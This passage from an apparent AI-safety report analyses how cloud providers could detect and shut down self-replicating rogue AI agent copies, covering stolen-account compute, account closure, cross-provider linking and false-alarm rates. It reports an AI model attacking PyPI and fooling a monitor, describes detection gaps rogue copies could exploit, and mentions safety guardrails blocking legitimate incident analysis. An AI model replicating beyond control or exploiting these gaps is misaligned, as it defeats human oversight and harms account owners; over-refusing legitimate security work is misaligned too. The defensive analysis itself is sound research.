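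A copy on a stolen chip could fund a successor much faster than a copy on a rented one. In the growth example, a copy had $14 left each day after paying its rent. If the account's owner paid the rent, the copy would keep all $85 it earned each day and could cover the $140 cost of setting up a successor on a legally rented chip in about 40 hours. To prevent this, the owner or the provider would have to notice the theft before then.

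How soon the owner notices depends largely on the account's usual spending. Eight H100s at the AWS price given earlier cost $48 an hour, or $1,152 a day. If a small business normally spends $100 a day, its bill would rise more than twelvefold, and a simple spending alert would catch that on the first day. For a company that spends $50,000 a day, the increase is 2.3%, which could easily pass for normal variation. If nobody noticed until the end of a 30-day billing period, the theft could cost about $34,600.

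A hard spending limit would work even if the owner never read the alert, but it could also shut down the owner's real service on a busy day. Requiring a person to approve any new type of machine is less disruptive. A web shop that has never rented an AI chip is unlikely to need one urgently, so a short delay would do almost no harm.

Once the account's owner complains, the provider has a customer who wants the servers shut down and may refuse to pay for them. If a rogue tenant uses its own account, there is no such owner to complain.

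### Closing the account

An investigation would usually start with a complaint or an alarm. The provider would check which customer was using the server at the time and ask them for an explanation. A written answer would be weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible one. An AI reviewer might also be easy to fool. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the PyPI incident, the monitor concluded from Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning that the attack was taking place in a simulation.

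Heim and colleagues describe several responses short of closing the account, such as reducing the customer's computing power or stopping a single job. Providers already suspend accounts routinely, but they can't currently block a particular model across all their customers, because that would require looking at the customers' code or data. So a provider could remove a rogue tenant's server but couldn't search its other machines for the same harness.

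If the provider cuts the server's network connection first, the copy can't send its notes and passwords elsewhere while the provider asks questions. This also preserves evidence that deleting the server would destroy. The provider can then save the contents of the disk and memory before it rents the chips to someone else. The weights would probably reveal little, since anyone can download them, but the harness and notes might list other accounts, payment details and the original instructions.

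Privacy rules limit what the provider can do with that copy. Heim and colleagues write that providers don't access customer data without permission, except when they must do so to keep their systems running or comply with the law. A provider could save the data unread and wait for the police to get a warrant. If the tenant used confidential computing, the saved memory might be unreadable even with a warrant.

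Investigators also need tools that won't block the analysis of an attack. Axios reports that when Hugging Face asked leading AI models to analyze an intrusion into its systems, their safety guardrails blocked much of the task, and the company turned to GLM, a family of open-weight models. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the intruders had touched. A small hosting company without Hugging Face's expertise might find nothing in the same log.

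After the suspension, the provider could warn other providers, the payment company and the police. If the account was in a false name, the payment trail would probably be the best lead. The suspension would not affect money in a shared wallet, since the provider controls only what the tenant has already paid it.

### Linking one account to others

Closing an account removes the copies on that account's server. Copies on other providers' servers and on home computers keep running, and they can open a new account if they still have money. So the provider needs to find out which other accounts belong to the same population.

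The growth model shows roughly how much this would help. In the earlier example, each copy pays for 0.1 new copies a day and 5% of copies are shut down each day, so the population grows. Suppose each of those shutdowns leads investigators to *k* more copies, which are also shut down. The daily loss becomes 0.05 × (1 + *k*), and growth stops when *k* reaches 1. If copies were better hidden and only 2% were shut down each day, each shutdown would have to lead to four more. Finding links between accounts could therefore stop the growth even if providers got no faster at noticing the first copy.

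A single provider can do much of this with its own records, but a population can rent from many providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in considering how to catch hidden training, assumes that a cloud provider's seemingly unrelated customers might all be working for one actor. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that providers could detect a job split across several clouds from data volumes and the internet addresses a group of machines communicates with, but finds this difficult unless the providers share information.

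The same approach could link rogue accounts. Providers could compare payment sources, contact details, login addresses and the outside machines that the servers communicate with. Files recovered from one server could also help. Matching weights would be weak evidence, since thousands of customers may have downloaded the same file, but two accounts with the same unusual harness and the same notes are almost certainly linked.

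Providers may find it harder to link rogue copies to one another than to link the parts of a split training run. Those parts have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas copies of an agent can work for days without communicating. Heim and colleagues also expect that a developer hiding a frontier training run would need more than ten large providers, and few companies are big enough to qualify. Rogue copies renting eight chips at a time would have many more sellers to choose from.

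Heim and colleagues note that providers already exchange some customer information to prevent fraud. Providers could build on this by sharing the details of accounts they have closed for abuse, which would be easier to justify than sharing records of every customer. But a match with a closed account should lead to a review rather than automatic suspension, because hundreds of unrelated people at a university or in an office building may share the same internet address.

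### False alarms, privacy and uncooperative hosts

Rogue tenants, if there are any, would be a tiny share of customers, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, 10 of them rogue, and a detector that flags 90% of rogue tenants and 3% of the others. It would flag 9 rogue tenants and about 3,000 innocent customers. If each review took an hour, the provider would spend over 300 hours for every rogue tenant it found. These rates are optimistic, because 3% is about the false-positive rate Rahman and Tajdari achieved for detecting training, which is much easier to recognize than a rogue tenant.

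Combining signals helps a great deal. If a second, independent signal had the same error rates and the provider reviewed only customers that triggered both, about 8 rogue tenants and 90 innocent customers would remain. Anthropic similarly filtered in stages when it widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access left 9.2 million for Claude to review, which turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. But Anthropic could read the text, while a cloud provider would have to rely on bills, traffic and complaints.

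Closer monitoring would also affect innocent customers. Records of logins and connections can reveal where someone works and whom they deal with, though chip readings don't reveal what a model writes. A wrongful suspension can take a small company offline, so the company would need a quick way to appeal to a person. A rogue tenant could also appeal, but it would earn nothing from the suspended server while it waited.

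Providers may have little reason to investigate a tenant that pays on time. Eight H100s bring in about $17,000 a month at November 2026 prices, and an investigation costs money whatever it finds. The chip shortage makes losing a tenant less of a concern, because another customer would probably rent the same chips within days. Fraud gives providers a stronger reason to act, but they have hardly any reason to act against a tenant that draws no attention, pays with legitimate money and harms no one, unless the law requires them to investigate.

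Some hosts may ignore complaints, or operate where no authority will make them respond. The company that connects such a host to the internet can still threaten to cut it off, and payment companies can stop serving it. These measures affect all the host's customers, so companies are likely to use them only after repeated abuse. By then, the tenant may have earned enough to move to another host.
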